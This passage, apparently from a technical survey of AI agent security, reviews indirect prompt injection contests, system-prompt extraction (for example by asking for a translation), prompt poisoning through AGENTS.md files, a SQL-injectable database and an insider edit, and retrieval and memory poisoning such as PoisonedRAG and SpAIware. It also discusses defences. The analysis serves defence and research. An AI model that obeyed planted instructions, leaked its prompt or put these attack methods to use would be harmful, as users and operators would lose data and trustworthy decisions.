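Gray Swan, a security firm, held a larger contest in late 2025 with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Participants planted text in an email, file or web page that an agent would read, and could try again as often as they liked. They could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information a real attacker usually wouldn't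 have. But most scenarios also required the agent's reply to conceal what it had done.

Attacks sometimes succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One set of nearly identical attack texts, which said that the model was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Texts that had worked against Opus 4.5 also worked against the other models, with success rates from 44% to 81% depending on the model.

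Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They suspected the test had become too easy, so they built a harder one.

In this test, the attacker's goal is a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's vital signs while the user books a tutor. A model may refuse a harmful instruction because it recognises the harm, even if it would otherwise have obeyed. With a harmless goal, the test measures only whether the model obeys the attacker's text. Sixteen attacking agents in eight teams share notes and their best texts, and each gets 20 tries per scenario, for a total of 320. The Gemini models ran without their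 usual external filters.

Two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, give recent results from Gray Swan's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. VentureBeat reports an attack by Shade, an adaptive tool built by Gray Swan, on Opus 4.8 acting as a coding agent.

| Test and model | Tries allowed | Attack success rate |
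|---|---|---|
| Public contest, 13 models | Repeated; 271,588 in all | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.5 | 1, 10 or 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% or 63% |
| Shade on a coding agent, Opus 4.8 | Rate for single attempts | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards |
| Gray Swan test, Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan test, Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Agent swarm, Gemini 4 Argon | 150 or 320 per scenario | 13% or 34% of scenarios |

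Opus 4.8 did worse against one attempt by Shade than against 15 attempts in the other test. Success rates therefore depend on the attacker and the setting as well as the model, so rates from different tests can't be used to rank models. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 on the same test is sounder and shows a real improvement.

Opus 5 also resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own evaluation. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might do, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still pass all of them about one time in twenty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gives similar or better results on every injection test it reports, but also says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

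Gemini 4 Argon looked just as secure against a weaker attacker, but less so against a stronger one. When older Gemini Flash models ran the swarm, it defeated Gemini 4 Argon in none of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries. When a copy of Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within 320. The same attacker succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios against each of three models with downloadable weights: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

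### How a small rate grows with repeated tries

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can place 100 orders with a malicious note in each would therefore probably get at least one wrongful refund from the agent.

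Real attempts are seldom independent. In the table, Opus 4.5 has a 4.7% attack success rate for one attempt, so the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The benchmark's measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. (The 63% matches the formula's result for a 1% rate only by coincidence.) The gap probably arises because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others, where further attempts add little. In the extreme case, a 1% average could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. The overall success rate would then stay at 1% however many attempts were made on each scenario.

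The public contest supports the same conclusion. It recorded about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios. If each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, and participants had spread their attempts evenly, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none.

An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the swarm test, 13% after 150 tries would imply 26% after 320 if every try had the same chance of success, but the result was 34%. This is weak evidence because the test had only 100 scenarios, but we would expect it from agents that share notes. Attackers can also reuse successful texts. Dziemian and colleagues reran texts that had once worked against Claude and GPT models, and at least half of them worked again on the same model. Once someone has found such a text, the average success rate over all attempts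 matters much less to the shop.

Defenders can also make use of attackers' repeated attempts. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their texts, and advises organisations to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack before it succeeds. A shop that blocks a customer after three suspicious notes allows far fewer than 100 attempts, unless the customer can open new accounts.

### Whether robust models are enough

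There is a serious case for relying on the model. Attack success rates have fallen, and attackers in tests have advantages that real attackers lack, such as hundreds of quick tries and a view of the conversation. Agents also have to act on some instructions from outside. A coding agent that ignored every installation guide would be useless, and deciding which instructions serve the user's task requires interpretation, which models keep getting better at. A robust model also protects decisions that no fixed rule covers. Companies employ people even though some of them fall for fraudulent emails, so if a model became harder to fool than a careful clerk, requiring a guarantee from it would hold it to a stricter standard than the clerk.

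*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robustness helps but argues that authorisation should not depend on the model's interpretation. The paper proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program. The model can request any action, but a check outside it blocks forbidden ones. If the model follows an instruction in the delivery note and the check refuses the payment, no security violation has occurred. The argument does not assume a hostile or weak model. It is meant to apply to any model, so it should still hold if a developer replaces the current one.

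The paper also conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences in which a model separates instructions from data. Its evidence is a long record of broken defences, first in image recognition and then in language models, which doesn't rule out a future success. The swarm results are more troubling for anyone relying on the model, because they suggest that better models also produce better attackers. A developer who tests a new model only against older attackers may find no weakness. Kurakin and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, conclude that defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone.

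Moving authorisation out of the model doesn't remove the need for interpretation. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that nobody can list in advance which files an agent will need to find a fault in a program. Its permissions have to change as it works, and some of those changes need a judgement too subtle for fixed rules. They would let a model make that judgement, but only on a narrow question and from structured information, without the raw text that an attacker may have written. This makes manipulation harder, but an attacker may still influence the facts in the structured information.

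How much the shop needs a robust model therefore depends on the claim. The shop's policy check can block an unapproved 350-euro refund whatever the delivery note contains, but it cannot verify whether an 80-euro kettle arrived cracked. If the text of a note leads the model to accept that it did, the payment will go through.

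## System prompts and other standing instructions

A model that reliably ignores instructions in a customer's delivery note will still follow its system prompt, because its developers trained it to. Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore change the model's decisions without fooling it. Reading the prompt is usually easier than editing it, but gives an attacker less power.

### What standing instructions contain and who can edit them

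The refund agent's prompt is a few lines long, but commercial prompts can run to thousands of tokens. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, collected real prompts of around 4,000 tokens. They divide the contents into a role for the model, output formats, tool instructions, reasoning steps and safety rules. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, obtained a 6,973-token prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by asking for it. Claude Code passes some work to helper agents with their own prompts. The prompt for the helper that explores code forbids it to create, modify or delete files.

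Some prompts also contain passwords and access keys. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tells developers to keep database credentials and similar secrets out of prompts.

Coding agents also load plain text instruction files, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. A team might write "run the tests before every change" in one of these files. Who can edit standing instructions depends on where they are stored, and often more people can edit them than are supposed to.

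| Where the text is | What it governs | Who can change it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Program code or a settings file shipped with it | Every session of the application | Developers, and anyone who can tamper with a release |
| A database | Every session, from the next time the software loads the prompt | Administrators, and any program with write access to the table |
| A global file on a user's computer | All of that user's sessions with one agent | The user, and any program the user runs |
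| A file in a project folder | Sessions that start in that folder | The project's contributors, and any program that can write to the folder |

In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security reported an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder (David, *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, 2026). The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but a step near the end had the agent install a malicious software package. Forever's monitoring blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. In the firm's own tests with a similar file, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. About half of Forever's customers had started a coding agent in Downloads, where browsers save files by default. The firm could not establish how the file got there, so the case proves that somebody prepared such a file but not that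 a campaign was under way.

A software package can also write the file itself. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an NVIDIA demonstration in which a malicious package writes a new AGENTS.md if it detects that it is running inside Codex. The developer then asks for a small change to a greeting, and Codex returns code with a hidden five-minute delay. The planted instructions also keep the delay out of the summary that a reviewer would read. According to daily.dev's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI replied that this adds little to the risk of a compromised package. That is a reasonable reply, because a malicious package that can write files can usually do worse things directly. But removing the package doesn't remove the instructions it wrote or the code that Codex produced under them.

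The agent itself may also edit its instructions. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 4,176 runs in which one kind of attack uses a bug report to get a coding agent to weaken its own instruction file. A single successful injection then affects every later session in that folder. A University of Washington study, summarised in *Bad Memory* (Vaughan, 2026), found that text already planted in memory and instruction files could succeed where injection from outside failed.

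### Whether a prompt can stay secret

Serpa and colleagues tested whether an attacker could extract a secret from the system prompts of all 363 text models in the 6 October 2026 catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Each system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. An attack counted as successful only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

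The attacker got the code from 296 models. Another 17 could not take part, mostly because they returned errors or produced no text, so the success rate among the models that answered was 86%. Much of this took little skill. A request to translate the instructions into French was enough for 116 models, and a request to rephrase them in simpler English worked on another 67. The attacking agent added 59 more in about five and a half hours without supervision. (French came first in the sequence, so the result doesn't show that French works better than other languages.)

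The 50 models that did not reveal the code include many of the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Roughly 2,700 further conversations, most of them with these models, produced only one more success. But the attacker, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is not among the strongest models, and it revealed the code when it was the target. A better attacker might succeed more often, as the swarm tests on Gemini 4 Argon suggest. The 50 also include a version of Hermes 3 built on the much older Llama 3.1, while a smaller version of Hermes 3 revealed the code, so not revealing it isn't always a sign of recent training.

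Each success shows that a model followed a user's request over an explicit system instruction at least once, but not how often it would do so, because Serpa and colleagues stopped counting after the first success. Their total counts a model that fails once in 100 conversations the same as one that always fails. The code was also meaningless, and they didn't test whether a model might be less likely to reveal it if the prompt called it a database password. The 86% doesn't describe the models people use most either, because the catalogue gives a little-known role-playing model the same weight as a popular one.

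A model's refusal to reveal its system prompt when asked directly is weak evidence that the prompt is secure. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) selected 46 prompts that seven models had all protected against direct questions. When they asked for the same text in the format of a configuration file, success rates were often above 90%, although only the form of the request had changed. They counted partial and paraphrased disclosures, which is a looser test than recovering an exact code, and the models were small or old. Rewriting the prompts with a reasoning model's help lowered the rates considerably, even though the new wording contained no rules aimed at these attacks.

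Zheng and colleagues report a 100% success rate in extracting system prompts from 41 commercial models, but for most of these models they had no copy of the real prompt to compare with the answers. Instead, they asked for the prompt repeatedly in different ways, used a program to score how similar in meaning the answers were to one another, and counted an average score of at least 0.7 as success. Only one extraction (2%), from Grok, was verbatim. Another 68% gave little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

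Agreement between answers is weak evidence that they are true, because a model can apparently repeat the same false account of itself. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one, however Zheng and colleagues asked. Some of the 41 may also have had little hidden text to find, because customers who use a model through a developer interface normally write the system prompt themselves.

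The results are more convincing where the true text was available for comparison. The prompt extracted from Claude Code's exploring helper scored 0.94 for similarity to a version that others had recovered from the program's files. The scores for Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, two coding tools with public source code, were 0.87 and 0.67. In a separate test on four models, adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average score only from 0.72 to 0.68. A long description of known extraction methods lowered it to 0.59, which still left much of the content exposed.

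Length and structure offer some protection against extraction. Li and colleagues tested 150 prompts on GPT-4o, in five levels from a short role description of about 100 tokens to the long commercial prompts. An existing attack recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and less when the software showed users only the final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool calls. Li and colleagues then built an attack that reconstructs a prompt part by part. It recovered 31% of the important terms on average, compared with 20% for the best earlier method.

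Their study also shows that similarity scores can mislead. In one example, the true prompt instructs the agent to read a user's calendar and summarise the meetings, while the "extracted" prompt instructs it to refuse. The two texts score 97% on one common similarity measure because they share most of their words. Zheng and colleagues used a better method, comparing meaning across whole texts, but a score of 0.7 still doesn't guarantee that an extracted rule is right.

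These averages can understate the risk of keeping a password in a prompt. Recovering a third of a 4,000-token prompt is a poor result for a competitor who wants to copy the product, but it may be all a thief needs if that third contains the password.

A developer should therefore write a prompt assuming that users will read it. The refund agent's prompt can state the 30-day rule, which customers are entitled to know anyway. The password for the payment system belongs in the payment tool, where the model never receives it. The 200-euro limit is a harder case, because a customer who knows it can claim 195 euros and avoid a human reviewer. The shop could leave the limit out of the prompt and let the policy check send larger claims to a human reviewer. The model might then promise a refund that the check holds back, which is a nuisance but not a security failure. Keeping the rest of the prompt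 private still slows an attacker's preparation, but no protection should depend on it.

### What counts as poisoning a prompt

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, gave the first formal definition of an attack that changes the prompt itself. In slightly simplified notation, such an attack finds a prompt s′ and a set of requests X for which

f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in X

- s is the original system prompt and s′ is the changed one.
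- x is a single user request.
- f is the response of the model, which stays the same throughout.

The definition requires only that X contain at least one request, so a changed prompt counts as "poisoned" if it alters a single answer. The definition doesn't require the change to be harmful or unauthorised. If the shop's own developers add "reply politely", nearly every answer changes and the condition is met. Taken literally, the condition can be met even when nobody has changed the prompt, because the model's answers vary by chance.

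A natural repair is to measure how much the decisions change. Let a(s, x) be the probability that the refund agent approves claim x under prompt s. Over n claims, the average change is

Δ = (1/n) Σ |a(s′, xᵢ) − a(s, xᵢ)|

If a new prompt turns 100 certain refusals among 1,000 claims into certain approvals and leaves the rest alone, Δ is 0.1. Chance no longer matters, since the formula compares probabilities instead of single answers. But if someone adds a line that approves every claim from one customer number, and that customer makes one claim in 1,000, Δ is at most 0.001 even though the attack has worked perfectly. Guo and Cai's low threshold still covers this case. The missing condition is that an edit is an attack when the person who made it had no authority to do so, however many answers it changes. Comparing the text of s′ with the approved text of s is a simpler way to find such edits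 than studying the agent's answers.

Guo and Cai tested five models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were judging the emotion of a sentence, recognising spam, finding flaws in code, solving logic problems and comparing decimal numbers. They changed the prompts in several ways and graded the effects as high, partial or absent.

Plain instructions in the changed system prompt, such as one to raise every score, worked on all models and tasks, as expected for models designed to follow that prompt. Training a model to rank system instructions above other text does not protect against this attack, and may make the model follow the changed prompt more closely. Examples with wrong answers mainly affected requests that resembled them, but they affected a wider range of requests when the attacker could also submit the first few messages of a conversation.

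The hardest change to spot used examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. One example concludes that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. The same method would wrongly make 7.18 greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. The change worked well on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, less well on the larger reasoning models and poorly on the smaller DeepSeek-R1. With DeepSeek-V3, asking the model to reason step by step gave users no protection. In the number task, only spelling out the correct method protected them, and a user who could do that would have little need for the model's answer. All five models are now old, so the differences between them matter less than the success of plain instructions. That success follows from how system prompts are supposed to work.

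### Lilli, Grok and Codex

CodeWall's test of McKinsey's Lilli platform shows how an outsider could reach the prompt. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall's automated tool found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's API endpoints. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those saved users' searches in the database. That endpoint used parameterised queries for the search text, but it inserted the names of the data fields directly into the SQL command, and a caller could choose those names. The tool tried 15 variations, learning more about the command from each error message, until the database returned real data. CodeWall says that a widely used security scanner had missed the flaw and that Lilli had been in use for more than two years.

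CodeWall told McKinsey about the flaw on 1 March and published its findings on 9 March. It reported that the database held 46.5 million chat messages and the records of 57,000 user accounts. CodeWall showed that it could read data, and says the same flaw also allowed it to write data. It suggests that a changed prompt could have slanted financial advice or put confidential details into answers that consultants would then paste into clients' documents. Both effects are plausible but remain conjecture, because CodeWall did not try either.

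The outside investigation's reassuring finding was about access to confidential client information. To show that the prompts had not been changed, an investigator would have to compare them with approved copies kept outside the database, or find a reliable record of every write.

The database's settings determine whether such a record exists. CodeWall's warning about a missing log trail applies to monitoring tools that watch only files and programs. A database can also record each write to a table, with the time and the old and new text, but many don't unless an administrator turns this on. Even then, the write would be recorded under Lilli's own database account, because SQL injection makes the application issue the command. An investigator would also need the web server's logs to trace the request's source. An intruder with wide write access could delete a log kept in the same database,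 so a copy has to be stored somewhere the application can't reach.

On 14 May 2025, after someone inside xAI changed its prompt, the company's Grok chatbot on the social network X began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that the change was unauthorised, had bypassed its review process for prompts and was made so that the bot would give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring. Users noticed the change within hours because the replies were so out of place. A subtler slant on questions about one politician or one product could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

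*Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026), a November report from the security firm Check Point, describes Haiou, a bundle of files that users install to remove the safety restrictions of Codex. Haiou also edits Codex's global instructions so that a greeting brings up an advertisement for a service that connects users to AI models. Check Point calls this "prompt adware". Its researchers saw no theft of company data and had no evidence that the advertised service was malicious. Haiou's developer had apparently tried Claude Code as well, but in Check Point's test Claude Code recognised the injected instruction and declined to follow it. Some models can therefore resist a suspicious addition to instructions they would normally follow, but an edit that raises a refund limit would look like an ordinary instruction.

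### Controls on changes

The first control is to store prompts where the application can read but not write them. Lilli's search function did not need to change system prompts. If its database account had had read-only access to the prompt table, or if the prompts had been in a separate system, the same flaw would still have exposed data but would not have let anyone rewrite the instructions. This control does little against an employee with legitimate write access, as in the xAI case. It is also awkward for coding agents, because users want to edit their own instruction files and their other programs usually run with the same permissions.

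Review by a second person guards against a harmful change by the employee. SecurityBuzz's *The Codex Trap* recommends that projects require named owners to approve changes to their agent configuration folders. The system must block changes that lack this approval, because somebody at xAI bypassed the company's review process. Reviewers also miss things. The file in the Downloads folder put its harmful step near the end of 13 kilobytes of harmless guidelines, and a reviewer who checks only the answers in Guo and Cai's number examples will find them all correct. Running the old and new prompts on a few hundred past claims before release would reveal a broad change in decisions, but would probably miss a rule that applies to one customer number, which a reviewer can spot by reading the prompt.

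A version history records each approved text, its author and its date, and lets the shop restore the last good version. It also limits the work after an incident. If the history shows that an unauthorised prompt was active from Tuesday to Thursday, and the intruder had no other access, the shop needs to re-examine only the claims from those days. But an intruder who writes directly to the live database creates no entry in a history kept elsewhere, so the shop will notice the change only if it regularly compares the live text with the latest approved version.

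A program can make this comparison with hashes, short fingerprints of a file that change whenever its content does. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes such a check at a small firm that runs an agent with real credentials. The scanner covers 116 instruction and settings files. It uses hashes to find new or changed files, then searches those for suspicious content such as hidden download commands. It caught all ten test files the firm had written to imitate recent attacks and wrongly flagged three of the 116 real ones. However, the content search weakens the hash check. Changing "200 euros" to "2,000 euros" alters the hash, but the scanner raises no alarm because it finds nothing suspicious in the text. For a handful of system prompts that rarely change, it would be safer to raise an alarm at every unapproved change.

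A daily scan can also leave a changed prompt in use for most of a day. A digital signature allows a check every time the software loads the prompt. The person who approves the text signs it with a secret key, and the software verifies the signature with a matching public key, refusing to start if even one character differs. If Lilli had worked this way, with the secret key stored outside the database, someone who rewrote a prompt could have stopped the system but could not have made it follow the new instructions.

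Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, extend signatures to the instructions that agents write for themselves or for other agents as they work. Their signature covers the text, an identifier, the prompt it came from and a policy. Each derived prompt inherits its parent's restrictions and can add to them but not remove any:

allowed(child) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

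The sign ∩ means that only permissions in all three sets remain. If the refund agent's original prompt has no access to staff records, no instruction derived from it can gain that access, even after the model has read a malicious email. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system, which also includes other defences, detected every attack in their tests without a false alarm. Rajagopalan works for the company that makes the platform the system runs on, and the mathematical guarantee is narrower than that result might suggest.

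A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved this exact text, but not that the text is sound or written in good faith. In this scheme, agents sign the prompts they derive, so an agent misled by a document will sign a bad instruction, and only the inherited policy limits the damage. An employee who is allowed to sign can also sign a harmful prompt, unless the system requires two signatures. Old prompts still have valid signatures, so an attacker could bring back a version with a known weakness if the software doesn't also check the version number. The program that verifies signatures becomes part of the trusted computing base, because an intruder who can replace it doesn't need to forge a signature.

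Publishing the prompt lets outsiders question its rules and look for problems, as users could after xAI released Grok's prompts. Researchers can also compare the published text with what they extract from the running system. Zheng and colleagues' extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 for similarity with the official text. But publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the company is using it, and a score of 0.89 doesn't rule out an extra sentence, which may be all that a change like the one in May 2025 requires. Only someone with access to the running system can check that its prompt is identical to the published one.

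## Retrieval corpora and agent memory

A system prompt is short and seldom changes, so someone can read all of it, sign it and compare the running copy with the approved one. Few retrieval corpora allow this, because a corpus can hold millions of passages, change every day and include text written by strangers. But the model receives only the few passages that the software selects for each request, so an attacker has to get text into the corpus and also get it selected.

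### How retrieval selects passages

Before any requests arrive, the software cuts each document in the corpus into passages, or "chunks", and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Semantic Chameleon*, a study of poisoned corpora, Thornton (2026) used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per passage. When a request arrives, the software turns the query into a vector in the same way, compares it with the passages' vectors and puts the k most similar passages into the context window. Thornton describes three to five as common values of k.

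The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the query's vector, d is a passage's vector, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ². The result is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a customer asks the refund agent about a kettle that arrived cracked seven weeks ago, and k is 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, each vector has two numbers, and the query's vector is (4, 3). The passage with the 30-day rule has the vector (3, 4), so its similarity to the query is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. Then someone adds a passage with the vector (15, 8), which scores (4×15 + 3×8) / (5×17) = 0.99.

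| Passage | Vector | Cosine | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added: "Customers may report cracked goods within 300 days" | (15, 8) | 0.99 | none | 1 |
| "Refunds for damaged goods go to the original card" | (12, 5) | 0.97 | 1 | 2 |
| "Customers must report transit damage within 30 days" | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 2 | 3 |
| "How to pack goods for return" | (5, 12) | 0.86 | 3 | 4 |

Before the change, the model reads the 30-day limit and should refuse the claim. Afterwards, the only time limit in its context window is the false one. An auditor who looks up the genuine rule in the handbook will find it unchanged.

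Many systems add steps to improve the results. Hybrid search combines cosine similarity with a score for shared keywords. A reranker, a slower model that reads the query and a candidate passage together, reorders the best candidates.

### From PoisonedRAG to realistic corpora

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which presented the first well-known attack of this kind, sets out two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. Retrieval has to select the passage for the attacker's target question, and the passage then has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues built each passage from one part that resembled the question and another that supported the false answer. Both parts mattered in tests on Natural Questions, a set of questions with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia. Copies of the question alone filled all the retrieved places but produced the false answer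 only 3% of the time. The supporting text alone filled about half of the places and produced the false answer for 69% of questions. The two parts together produced it for 97%.

The attack needed only five added passages per question, in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Five were enough because a passage competes only with others close to the same question, however large the rest of the corpus is. The software also retrieved exactly five passages, so the poisoned ones usually filled nearly the whole selection and left the model with little genuine text to compare them with.

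In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added more passages with the correct answer to the retrieval corpora. PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% with the original corpus to 11% with a medium expansion and 3% with a large one. The most persistent of the 13 attacks they tested still succeeded for 20% of questions on the largest version of Natural Questions and 44% on the largest version of MS MARCO, a corpus of web documents.

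For the refund agent, a deadline stated in one passage is therefore easier to displace than one that also appears in the terms of sale and the list of common questions. But repetition also makes the handbook harder to keep up to date. If the shop changes 30 days to 45, staff have to find every copy, and the agent may retrieve any they miss instead of the new rule.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran PoisonedRAG in October, both with one added passage and with five. They used 100 questions from each of two sets and retrieved five passages for each question.

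| Test and model | Corpus | Added passages per question | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, PaLM 2 | Natural Questions, 2.7 million texts | 5 | 97% |
| Zou and colleagues, PaLM 2 | HotpotQA, 5.2 million texts | 5 | 99% |
| Zou and colleagues, PaLM 2 | MS MARCO, 8.8 million texts | 5 | 91% |
| Dahal and Xiong, Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 1 or 5 | 64% or 92% |
| Dahal and Xiong, Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 1 or 5 | 60% or 96% |
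| Dahal and Xiong, Llama 3.1 70B | HotpotQA | 1 or 5 | 57% or 95% |

A single passage is therefore often enough, and the larger Llama model did hardly better than the small one. But these rates count every answer that contains the attacker's phrase, including answers that mention the false claim to reject it. Even with a clean corpus, the small Llama model produced the phrase for 17% of the HotpotQA questions. When another model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, the rate for one added passage on HotpotQA fell from 60% to 35%, with another 9% uncertain. The judge matched human reviewers on 64 of the 69 answers for which it gave a clear verdict, but it was uncertain about 26 more.

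Real systems also process documents more heavily than most tests do. *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier experiments often used documents too short to need splitting into chunks. In a long document, a false claim may end up in a different chunk from the words that match the question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that many attacks weaken substantially behind a reranker and that their success varies with chunk size. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) also measured large drops in attack success. All three papers present attacks adapted to these steps, so the drops are better evidence about the older attacks than about how much protection the steps will give in future.

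Thornton found the same pattern with hybrid search. He planted pairs of documents in a corpus of 67,941 posts from a computer security forum. Vector search alone retrieved both documents in 19 of 50 attacks, and hybrid search in none. In a smaller test on a sample of 2,000 posts, he designed the documents to match keywords too, and 20% to 44% of attacks got both into the results.

Thornton also put planted documents directly into the context windows of five models, in 15 scenarios each. GPT-5.3 passed on the harmful content in seven scenarios and Llama 4 in 14. The planted text explained, for example, how to switch off login checks, which a model may recognise as dangerous and refuse to repeat. A false return deadline would not trigger that kind of refusal. None of these experiments included models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it is still unknown how often the newest models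 would accept a false passage.

### False facts and hidden instructions

A poisoned passage can carry a hidden instruction or a false fact. Filters that search for commands miss false facts such as the 300-day deadline. Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text doesn't stop them either, because the model is supposed to use the facts it retrieves.

A system needs something to compare a false fact with before it can reject it. Training can provide this for public knowledge, but not for private details such as this shop's return deadline. One of Zou and colleagues' examples makes the system answer that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, which most models could recognise as wrong. TrustRAG, one of the defences that Dahal and Xiong tested, filters suspicious passages and then uses what the model learned in training to settle conflicts. On HotpotQA with one added passage, it reduced endorsed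 false answers from 35% to 11%. It would probably do less for a private handbook, because the model has no independent knowledge of the rules.

Attackers can also word a false answer as a correction based on the latest data, as *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) describes. A genuine correction to the handbook would look much the same, so a filter that removed all such passages would keep the agent working from outdated rules.

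Other filters look for traces of manipulation, such as odd wording or an unusually close match with the question. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 did not report how often the filter rejected genuine passages at the setting used. At least eight evaluations used poisoned passages that contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's published code generates them. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from the original PoisonedRAG passages, retrieval still selected 93% of them for their target questions. RAGuard, a filter they had rebuilt from its description, missed 19% of the passages with the question and 76% without it, so much of its apparent accuracy had depended on a copied question that an attacker can leave out.

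Detection also depends on the number of poisoned passages. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that check the retrieved passages' similarity scores and make the system decline to answer if the pattern looks unusual. At a setting meant to raise false alarms on 1% of clean questions, both caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA that added one passage, but none of the 96 that added five. This is probably because one poisoned passage stands out among four genuine ones, whereas five poisoned passages have similar scores. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the share of endorsed false answers on HotpotQA from 35% to 61%.

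### Memory as a corpus the agent writes

Agents often store their memories as vectors too, as Kim and colleagues note in their survey, and search them by meaning. A poisoned memory therefore has to meet the same two conditions as a poisoned passage. But an attacker can plant one without write access to the memory if the agent reads text the attacker wrote and saves part of it.

An attack called SpAIware exploited this in the ChatGPT app for macOS. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the attack began when the app processed a document or website containing planted instructions. The app saved these instructions through its "Memories" feature, which is meant to hold the user's own preferences. In every later conversation, the saved instructions made the app display an invisible image whose web address included the user's text. Loading the image sent that text to the attacker's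 server.

The paper attributes the attack to several failures. Outside text could alter a store that the app trusted, the app could contact any server at any time, and private information could flow to a server that had no right to it. Blocking the app's access to unknown servers would have stopped the theft, but the planted note would have stayed in memory and could still have slanted the app's answers.

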